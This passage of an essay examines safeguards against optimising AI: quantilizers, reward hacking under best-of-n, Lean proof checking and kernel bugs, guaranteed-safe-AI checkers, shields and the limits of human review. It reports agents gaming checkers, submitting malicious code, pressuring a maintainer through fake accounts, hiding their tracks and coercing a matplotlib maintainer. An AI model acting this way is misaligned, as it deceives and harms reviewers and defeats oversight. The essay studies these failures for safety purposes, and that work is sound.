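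The guarantee also assumes that actions have no large hidden benefits. Suppose half of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful half scores higher on the objective, a quantilizer with q = 50% chooses only harmful actions, and the average falls to −100. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

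He also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed objectives. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but scored points for being far to the right, so an ordinary optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a robot that was supposed to hop forwards scored points for leaning, and it leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the optimiser on the intended task in all three games. However, a quantilizer clearly beat simple imitation only in the hopping game, and in the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee against harm applied only in the pinball game, so it did not predict how useful a quantilizer would be.

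### How extra selection can make answers worse

Even when no disaster is possible, stronger selection can make results worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested best-of-n with a small language model on questions that have a known correct answer. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose from 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Choosing from 512 answers takes only nine bits of selection. The 512-fold bound would not have helped, because many of the model's answers were wrong to begin with.

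This is another example of Goodhart's law, because the reward model makes its largest mistakes on strange answers, which a wider search finds more often. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers to the mathematics problems. When the predictions are poor, the answer is probably unusual, so their method lowers the answer's score. With this penalty, accuracy on the mathematics problems peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers, but accuracy on the reasoning tasks fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked much better on the reasoning tasks, reaching 22.1% with 512 answers.

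Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It may keep rising, for instance, or rise to a peak and then fall. Developers can look for the peak by comparing the reward model's scores with a more reliable measure of quality on a sample of answers. In one of their simulations, the reward model misjudged only the top 5% of answers. This error matters even at small n, because the best of 50 answers comes from the top 5% about 92% of the time.

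More computing power can't fully make up for a poor reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that in the worst case any selection method falls short of the ideal by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²),

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on typical answers. C measures how much more often an ideal source would produce the desired answers than the model does. If C is 100 and the reward model is typically wrong by 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.25 on a scale where a perfect answer might score 1. They also designed a method that rejects some high-scoring but improbable answers, and proved that its results don't get worse as n grows.

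Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are more favourable to best-of-n. They measure how often a judge would prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary answer from the same model. By this measure, best-of-n is as good as any method if developers choose n well, but too large an n still leads to reward hacking. Their remedy is to penalise making answers many times more likely than they originally were. A quantilizer limits the same ratio.

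These results are about wrong or unhelpful answers, which developers can count. Nobody can tune n this way to prevent a disaster that has never happened, because there are no cases to measure.

### Rewriting and summarising

A layer that rewrites plans can also narrow the output. The number of bits that get through depends on how many different results the rewriting can produce. Translating a plan into French hardly narrows the output, since different plans lead to different translations. Making an AI fill in a form with ten questions and four possible answers to each narrows the output to 20 bits.

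Small details of an output can carry many bits of selection. There are about 8 × 10^47 ways to order forty repair steps, so the order alone can carry up to 159 bits. An engineer who always does the steps in the standard order removes all of these bits, including any that the optimiser used to produce a side effect.

This limit holds even if the optimiser predicts exactly how an engineer will redraw each plan and scores the plans accordingly. If the engineer only ever builds one of 1,000 standard designs, the optimiser can only choose among those 1,000. It can still aim for the worst of them, so every one has to be safe.

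Summaries are less narrow than they look. English prose carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so a 20-word summary carries about 100 bits, enough to pick one plan out of about 10^30. Summarising a long plan removes most of its hidden details but leaves the optimiser almost free to choose the strategy.

### Short plans that are hard to find

In the 2021 chat, Ngo described a planner that would work mostly on the task and hardly at all on manipulating its readers. His example was one that gives only a short, high-level description of each plan. Yudkowsky replied that the danger comes from "how hard the agent has to work" to find the plan. He could easily write a safe program that prints a short, high-level plan such as "Hey Richard, go save the world!" If a short plan could save the world, he asked, why hadn't people already thought of it? He argued that finding it must have required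 accurate predictions about many complicated things, and that a system that can make those predictions is dangerous unless it aims exactly where people want. If the plan was easy to find, he doubted that it would be powerful enough to help.

Yudkowsky is right that a plan's length reveals little about the search behind it, because 100 bits can hold the result of an extremely thorough search. But a result can be hard to find without being dangerous to use. An AI might need a year of computing to work out which of 1,024 approved drugs treats a disease, and doctors would still receive only ten bits, identifying a drug they already know. His reply is stronger when the short answer can name a strategy that nobody has examined. It also applies to harm the AI might do while computing, which a limit on its final answer can't prevent.

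Short plans also leave people to work out the details, and they will often want to ask the planner for help. Ten 20-word answers to their questions would give them about 1,100 bits in total, and they may judge each answer only on its own.

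## Can a program check the output before it takes effect?

People who judge a planner's answers one at a time may miss their combined effect. A program can check a long output as a whole, and flattery can't sway the program. But the program needs a specification, a precise statement of the conditions the output must meet.

Mathematics comes closest to letting a program check an AI's output before it takes effect. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that if a machine-readable proof were all it took to save the world, "I would pivot there!" But he said he didn't know how to build an AI that proves theorems "without killing everybody". He was also assuming that nobody would need the AI to explain its theorems to people.

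### How a proof checker decides

Lean, the language of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, treats a proof as an object that has to fit a statement. For example, the proof of "if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true" is a small function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B, in that order, and returns them in reverse. A program called the kernel checks that the first thing returned is a proof of B and the second a proof of A. If the function returned them in the original order, the kernel would reject it, because the first thing returned would be a proof of A instead of B. Long proofs consist of many steps like this.

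Lean's kernel checks only whether each step of a proof is valid, so people don't have to trust the proof's author, even if an AI found the proof by a method nobody understands. People who rely on the result also have to confirm that the author added no extra axioms and left no gaps marked "sorry", Lean's keyword for a missing proof.

Persuasive wording can sway a human reviewer, but it doesn't affect whether a kernel accepts a proof. An AI rewarded whenever the kernel accepts a proof has a control incentive over the verdict, but if the kernel works correctly, the AI can earn the reward only by finding a valid proof. This is a rare case where scoring an output as delivered is harmless.

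Until recently, this kind of checking was too slow for most mathematics. Thomas Hales led a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, and it took about 20 years of human work (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

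### The local smoothing conjecture

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. It states that waves can't stay extremely focused in one place for long. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. The models produced the final proof on 18 October and had a version in Lean the next day, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October and put both versions online.

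Lean worked very well as a layer here. It took a day to turn an argument that might have contained any number of mistakes into one that a program had checked line by line, and nobody had to judge whether the model was honest.

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but it may not be a correct translation of Sogge's conjecture. Conjectures of this type claim that a single bound works for every wave. A careless translator might instead write that every wave has some bound, which could be different for each one. The two sentences look alike, but the second is nearly trivial, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. A person who knows the subject has to read the formal statement to rule out this kind of mistake.

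### When the theorem is not the one people wanted

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a simple case. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of at least 3. Someone could write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers a, b and c. That version looks right and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

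The mistake is easy to spot in two lines of code. Other statements are much longer because they depend on definitions that Lean's main library doesn't have yet. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

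That is good evidence against honest mistakes, because a garbled version of a true theorem is often false, as with Fermat, and a false statement has no proof. The evidence is much weaker if one AI writes both the definitions and the proof and gets a reward when Lean accepts them, because the AI could search for a version that is easy to prove.

In other documented cases, the theorem checked was not the one advertised. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, announced the release of 722 papers with results from an internal model. By Xena's count, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those (13%) the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had only provided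 some Lean code to go with the papers and had never claimed that it always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reported in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They considered one of the most important results, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, fairly safe from a mismatch. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function involved, which leaves little room for rigging.

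OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is weak evidence that formal checking catches mistakes. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so three papers picked at random would all lack it about 17% of the time. The three withdrawals may also not count as separate cases if they share one error.

Designers can reduce the problem by having people write the statement, using definitions that other people have already checked, and having the AI supply only the proof. The AI then can't choose an easier statement to prove.

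### When the checker is wrong

A kernel is itself a program and can have bugs, so Lean's designers kept its kernel small. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), a project to verify a checker for Lean, nobody reported a bug that let the kernel of Lean 3, an earlier version, accept a false theorem.

That changed on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, which was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains what happened. When the kernel processed a certain kind of nested definition, it dropped some of the parts before checking them. An author could put nonsense in one of those parts and use it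 to prove anything, including that false is true. On 28 July another user reduced Kumar's file to a short proof that false is true, and the Lean team posted a fix an hour later.

The false disproof had also passed a second checker, nanoda, which a different programmer had written in a different language. Nanoda did inspect the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug. That bug made nanoda accept exactly the kind of nonsense that the skipped part contained. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

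Paulson (2026), who works on a rival proof assistant, is pessimistic about second checks in *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a kernel, and he compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. De Moura replies that the second check did make cheating harder, because the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. He adds that people who rely on the second check should keep both programs up to date. The developers of nanoda had already fixed its bug, so an up-to-date version would have rejected Kumar's file.

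A second checker helps more against honest mistakes than against an optimiser trying to get a false theorem accepted. If two checkers each miss one honest mistake in a million and fail independently, both miss the same mistake only once in a trillion. The optimiser's errors aren't random, because it can read the source code of both checkers and look for a single proof that gets past them, as Kumar's did.

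Another bug from July 2026 was in how people ran the checker. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean files can contain metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean loads the file. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a metaprogram could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if both ran in the same process, where a malicious metaprogram already had cruder ways to cheat. A layer that runs the optimiser's code alongside its own lets part of the output take effect before checking it. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author for an opinion on its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author opened the 13 million lines only inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, as a precaution in case the code deleted files.

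By October the Lean team had responded to both problems. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that exports a finished proof and rechecks it inside a sandbox. On a stricter setting, the command also runs four other checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under close human supervision. Con-leche checks Lean's entire mathematics library in about 100 seconds, so the added safety takes very little time.

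Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so people still have to trust that kernel, at least on this one proof. They also have to trust the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code. To guard against compiler bugs, the team made a second version of con-leche in another language. An attacker now has to find a flaw that several very different programs share.

Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, considers deliberate cheating a theoretical worry so far. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he writes that he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. Systems rewarded for accepted proofs will have more reason to try as the theorems get harder, since exploiting a bug in the checker would then take less work than an honest proof.

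### What people do with an accepted proof

Mathematicians want explanations, whereas Yudkowsky's exception assumed that nobody would need the AI to explain anything. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on Bryce Kerr, a mathematician who had produced a simpler version of one of OpenAI's results. Instead of reading AI papers directly, Kerr generally asks an AI to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. The AI's explanations haven't been through a checker, even though the theorem has.

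The written version of a proof may not have been checked either. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines another of OpenAI's results, about equations that describe moving fluids, and finds that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI that translates an argument into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the translation, and it may change the argument to get it accepted. The Lean proof can then be valid while the text people read contains an error. The paper also proves that no program can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing, which is a harder problem than predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result is about handling all possible texts, and a particular theorem may still be easy to translate carefully.

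Proof files can also carry a lot of information unrelated to the theorem. If the AI that wrote the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem had a free choice between two equivalent steps on each line, its choices could carry 13 million bits. People who worry about hidden messages could delete the file after checking it and publish only whether the proof is valid. They would then learn just one bit about a statement they wrote themselves.

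Mathematicians would lose most of what they want from a proof if they saw only a one-bit verdict on whether it was valid. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that a flood of unread proofs uses up the attention this requires. OpenAI seems to accept part of this argument. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups that would make sense of them. DeMillo and Lipton's complaint is about the health of mathematics, but it also matters for safety, because the one-bit version of the layer is the safest and the people who use it will want to see more than that one bit.

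### Turning a plan into a theorem

Most people want AI to do things other than prove theorems. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky considered science more dangerous than mathematics, and Ngo guessed that this was because people have to understand and judge a scientific result, while a program can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one reason and gave two more. Science requires hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model the world. It also usually requires experiments, and designing an experiment means searching for actions that will have particular consequences.

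Yudkowsky said that an AI that only analysed data it had no part in collecting, such as old records from a particle collider, would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He couldn't think of a way to save the world with such an AI.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by David Dalrymple (davidad), proposes separating three jobs that a single AI might otherwise do together: learning how the world works and what people want from it, planning, and acting. AI systems help people build a formal model of the world, which people must understand as well as they understand existing science. Other AI systems help people write down what must not happen. An optimiser then searches for a plan, and a checking program works out how well it does in the model. Nobody runs the plan until the checker has established a high-confidence bound and the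 people affected have reviewed the plan.

A commenter on the post explained the idea with a task Yudkowsky often used as a test, which is to put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate, without any other large effect on the world. The goal is to write a logical statement such that anyone who has a proof of it also has a safe plan for the task. If this worked, it would turn a task in the world into the kind of problem Yudkowsky said he would pivot to.

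People don't know exactly how the world works, so the checker uses a whole set of models that should include something close to the truth. A plan π passes if

P_M(π meets the specification) ≥ 1 − ε for every model M in the set,

where ε is the risk that people are willing to accept. Suppose they require a 95% chance of success and there are three models of how a valve behaves. Plan 1 succeeds with probability 99.9% in two of them and 90% in the third, where the valve sticks in cold weather. Plan 2 succeeds with probabilities of 97%, 96% and 98%. Both plans average over 95%, but the checker rejects Plan 1 because one model gives it only 90%. The set can also contain every mixture of these models at no extra cost, since a plan can't do worse in a mixture than in the worst of the models that went into it.

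The set has to be wide enough that any harm shows up in at least one model. But if someone adds a model in which the pipes burst no matter what anyone does, every plan fails. The commenter thought much of the proposal's difficulty lies in finding a set between these extremes, and suggested demonstrating it on a small example first. davidad agreed that the work should start with worlds much simpler than the real one.

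In 2024 Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others described a general version of this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The approach has three parts: a world model, a specification, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the world model. By then Dalrymple considered his original draft largely out of date. He had replaced it with a plan called Safeguarded AI for a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

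Like a narrow output, this check works whatever the optimiser's goals are. Even if the optimiser is waiting for a chance to deceive people, the checker rejects a plan that fails the specification in the model. As with Lean, the search can use powerful AI that nobody trusts, because davidad lets the AI's suggestions speed up the checker but never change its answer. But the checker can't prevent harm during planning.

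davidad also argues that if any of his assumptions is wrong, people will find out before they run anything, so the project would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for the checker. If it can't verify any useful plans, people end up with nothing to run. It is less convincing for the world model, because a model that leaves out something important can still produce plans that pass.

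### Shields and backup controllers

Robots and vehicles have to act many times a second, which leaves no time to prove a theorem about each action. Researchers who train such systems by reinforcement learning sometimes add a shield, which uses a model of the surroundings to block any action that could make an accident unavoidable.

Suppose a robot is 4 metres from a wall and moving at 3 metres per second. Each second it can keep its speed or brake, which slows it by 1 metre per second before it moves. If it brakes now, it moves 2 metres, then 1, and stops 1 metre from the wall. If it keeps its speed, it moves 3 metres and is 1 metre from the wall. Even if it then brakes, it moves 2 metres in the next second and crashes. The shield therefore blocks the robot from keeping its speed, even though the crash wouldn't happen until the next second.

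Designers can work out the permitted actions in advance. They list every state in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Then they remove each state from which no action is certain to lead to a state on the list, and repeat this until the list stops shrinking. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a state still on the list.

Engineers use a similar arrangement called run-time assurance. An untrusted controller normally runs the machine while a monitor watches it. If the machine gets close to a dangerous state, the monitor hands control to a simple, trusted backup. F-16 fighter jets have a system like this, in which the pilot is the untrusted controller and the backup pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground.

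These guarantees can fail if the model is wrong. If the robot's floor is wet and braking slows it by only half a metre per second each second, it needs 7.5 metres to stop instead of 3. A shield designed for a dry floor will let it get too close to stop in time. One designed for a wet floor is safe in both cases, but on a dry floor it makes the robot start braking much earlier than it needs to.

Training with a shield in place can also create problems. If the designers reward the robot for the outcome after the shield steps in, it may learn to drive at full speed and rely on the shield to brake, making it more dangerous without the shield. If they instead penalise it for each blocked action, it learns to avoid those actions. But it may also learn which dangerous actions the shield fails to block, as Farquhar and colleagues' imagined agent learned to disguise its ransomware.

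Both designs need a safe state that the system can reach quickly. A robot can stop, and a fusion reaction dies out within seconds if the plant stops heating and fuelling it. There is no such state for a patient who has already taken a drug, or for a company halfway through buying another company.

### The fusion plant's specification

Suppose the people running the fusion plant require a proof that each maintenance plan will keep radiation outside the building below a legal limit. The plan that breaks open the vacuum chamber and fires a nut out of the window would pass, because the nut isn't radioactive. A plan that pours toxic waste into a river would also pass.

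The specification doesn't mention flying objects, so someone has to add them to rule out the nut. A better world model wouldn't help, because the verifier would still accept the plan even if the model predicted the nut's flight perfectly. The waste could get through because of a gap in the model instead. If the specification forbids toxic releases but the model includes no chemistry, the verifier can correctly prove that nothing toxic is released in the model. In that case, someone has to improve the model.

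The same thing happens with verified software. A tester of a program with formal proofs of correctness found two bugs, neither of which contradicted the proofs. One bug let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in the software that runs compiled Lean programs, which the proofs assumed would work.

Adding more rules helps less than it seems to when a strong optimiser is choosing the plan. Suppose 1,000 plans would repair the reactor, and 100 of them do hidden harm, ten for each of ten kinds of harm. The specification covers nine of these kinds, so the verifier removes 90 harmful plans and leaves 910, of which ten are harmful. A plan picked at random from these would be harmful about 1% of the time. But harmful plans are often cheaper, because safety costs money. If the ten that remain are also the ten cheapest, an optimiser that minimises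 cost picks a harmful plan every time.

Defenders of formal specifications can reply that a specification can list what is allowed to cross the boundary of the plant, instead of listing the harms: water comes in, helium and electricity go out, and everything else stays below a small limit. The nut and the toxic waste both break this rule, even if no one had thought of either. davidad is optimistic about specifications partly because researchers have made progress in defining such boundaries mathematically.

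This is an improvement, and it works best when the task is small. A sealed box that has to turn water into electricity for a week needs few exceptions. A real plant gives off heat and noise, emails its suppliers, and has staff, lorries and spare parts going in and out every day. Each of these needs an exception, and an exception for emails lets out anything that can be written in an email.

Critics replying to davidad's post also objected that people don't have a formal specification of what they want, and are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. They asked why the checker shouldn't use people's informal judgement directly. davidad answered that informal judgement is inconsistent, and that a specification only needs to rule out some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a basic minimum, such as everyone keeping access to the resources they need to live at least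 as well as before. He compared this to laws, which have reduced bad behaviour by drawing clear lines. He also pointed out that every one of Google's several billion lines of code has been reviewed by at least three people.

A specification like this might let the nut through but stop a plan that fills the world with self-replicating machines. The comparison with law is only partly reassuring, though. Courts can interpret a law after someone has found a loophole, and the people looking for loopholes are about as clever as the people who wrote it. A verifier applies the specification as written, before anyone knows about any loopholes, and the optimiser may be much better at finding them than people are.

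The strongest protection in davidad's design may be that the planner learns about the world only through the same formal model that the checker uses. If the model leaves out chemistry, the planner can't deliberately poison anyone, because it has no concept of poison. It may still poison someone by accident, and a thorough search will tend to favour plans whose outcomes the model overrates. Developers would also have to accept a planner limited to what people have understood and written into the model, while their competitors use systems that learn from everything.

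## How well do human reviewers work as the layer?

Critics of davidad's design asked why people shouldn't judge plans informally. A person can object to a nut flying out of a window even if nobody has written a rule about flying objects. But the reviewer has to understand the output, foresee what it will do, and resist being influenced by whatever produced it. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another, as when an engineer understands every line of the maintenance plan but doesn't foresee that a nut might fly out of the window.

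### Judging work the reviewer could not have done

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how people judge outputs from models trained for human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models answered questions about long stories and wrote programs, and people had three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct. Training made the outputs more convincing but not more accurate. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs.

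Later work has weakened this result. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports that the training code cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The program that scored the answers never received the story. The critics reran one of the experiments with a newer model and gave both the model and the scorer the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it fell from about 52% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The critics didn't repeat the tests on people, and they accept that training for approval can reward misleading answers.

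The faulty set-up is still relevant to human review. A judge who can't see the story can only reward an argument for sounding right, and the same is true of a human reviewer who sees an AI's conclusion without the evidence behind it.

Outputs can also mislead without containing errors. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). A reviewer who checks each sentence for mistakes could miss most of this.

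Asking the AI to reconsider is an unreliable way to correct its errors. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" changed models' answers in 4–11% of cases, although it gave them no new information. If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the question makes it change 8% of its right answers and 8% of its wrong ones, it loses about seven right answers and corrects at most one wrong one. The question helps only if wrong answers are much more likely to change than right ones.

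*Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, warns that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. STOC therefore requires a 20–30 minute video for its 2027 meeting in which an author explains the main ideas and difficulties. *Author Video Instructions* allows authors to prepare their slides with AI, but a human author has to give the talk. STOC's call for papers also requires authors to disclose any substantive use of AI, and the papers are public and carry their authors' names.

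Explaining a result is a harder test than approving it. An organisation could apply this test to its reviewers by asking them to say what each part of a plan is for before they accept it. The test has limits, because an author can give a clear talk about a proof that contains a mistake, and can rehearse the talk with an AI. STOC describes its rules as experiments and won't announce its decisions on papers until February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well the rules work.

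### Foreseeing what a command will do

Reviewers of computer commands often understand the text of a command but lack the facts that determine its effect. A command that discards unsaved changes does no harm if there are none. Uploading code may be routine if the store is private, but may leak a company's secrets if it is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes giving an automatic checker both kinds of information before it judges a command, and human reviewers need them just as much.

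In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role that gave full administrative control of the account. The request sounded harmless, so a person approving the command would have had to know what the role allowed to spot the problem.

People seem to object more often when they see where the work is heading. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for writing and running software, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to run a single command. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many harms they foresee. But they can at least disagree with a plan, whereas a single command may give little sign of its purpose.

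### What happens to attention

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. The 97% approval rate for commands doesn't prove that reviewers are fatigued. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Measuring how well people review requires showing them commands they should reject.

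Anthropic tested how well people review permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command was actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

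The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic published the figures when it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the weaknesses of manual approval. Even so, such a low catch rate for clearly dangerous commands counts against any layer that depends on people approving actions all day.

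Many users also avoid some or all permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

Reviewers can also fail while paying attention, through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. All of them were qualified to do the task themselves. A reviewer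 who couldn't have produced the output has even less basis for questioning the machine's answer.

### Planting faults in the queue

A participant in the fusion-plant thread suggested keeping reviewers alert by having a second AI add obviously sabotaged work to the queue. Airports similarly use software that occasionally inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test.

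People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, a simple laboratory version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

These figures suggest how many faults a designer might need to plant. Suppose real faults are extremely rare. If one output in a hundred is a planted fault, reviewers might still miss about 30% of the faults. If one in ten is planted, they might miss about 16%, but they would have to review about 11% more outputs to do the same amount of real work. To match the best result, half the outputs they reviewed would have to be planted faults. The numbers for code or engineering plans could be very different,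 but a few planted faults a year probably wouldn't keep reviewers alert.

Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that when targets are rare, people mostly become readier to say that nothing is there, but they don't get worse at telling a tool from other objects. Planted faults may therefore lead to more false alarms as well as more catches, because they make reviewers readier to object. The group also found that short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people stay careful when targets became rare again. Such practice could take less work than filling the real queue with planted faults.

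Planted faults can also be used to measure how well the layer works. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted faults, their true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between about 70% and 87%. Without such a test, an organisation may not learn that its reviewers miss faults until after an accident. The system has to stop any planted fault that a reviewer approves, because otherwise the test could cause an accident.

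The main weakness of planting faults is that somebody has to think of them first. The critic in the fusion-plant thread accepted that the method might work for a known list of dangers, but said it gives no defence against threats nobody has imagined. The method may also make reviewers seem more reliable than they are when a strong optimiser produces the work. Reviewers may become very good at finding obvious sabotage but still miss a harmful plan that survives the optimiser's search, because it may look just like a good one.

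### When the reviewer becomes a target

Alert, well-informed reviewers can still be talked into approving something. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models and measured how far their opinions moved. Training the models to persuade increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

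A professional reviewer might be harder to persuade than the participants, who were discussing politics and hadn't been asked to look for reasons to refuse. But the models persuaded people largely by supplying a lot of information, and a reviewer with ten minutes can't check fifty factual claims.

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to influence a real reviewer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had asked agents to break into a simulated computer network and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

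In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It then made several fake accounts and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

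The maintainer was the last layer between the code and the project's users, although AISI hadn't planned this and the maintainer hadn't agreed to it. Mythos 5 treated the project as a way into the network, so it had a control incentive over the maintainer's verdict. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to complete within bounds. These conditions differ from ordinary use, but the agent also misbehaved in some runs with the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

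AISI says human judgement helped stop the worst outcomes, but that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. A single refusal is also weak evidence about reviewers in general, because another maintainer, or the same one on a busier day, might have accepted the code.

Anthropic (2026) describes an earlier case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected an agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into changing the decision. Reviewers who work in public under their own names may need protection from retaliation as well as from deception.

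### Replaying the incident

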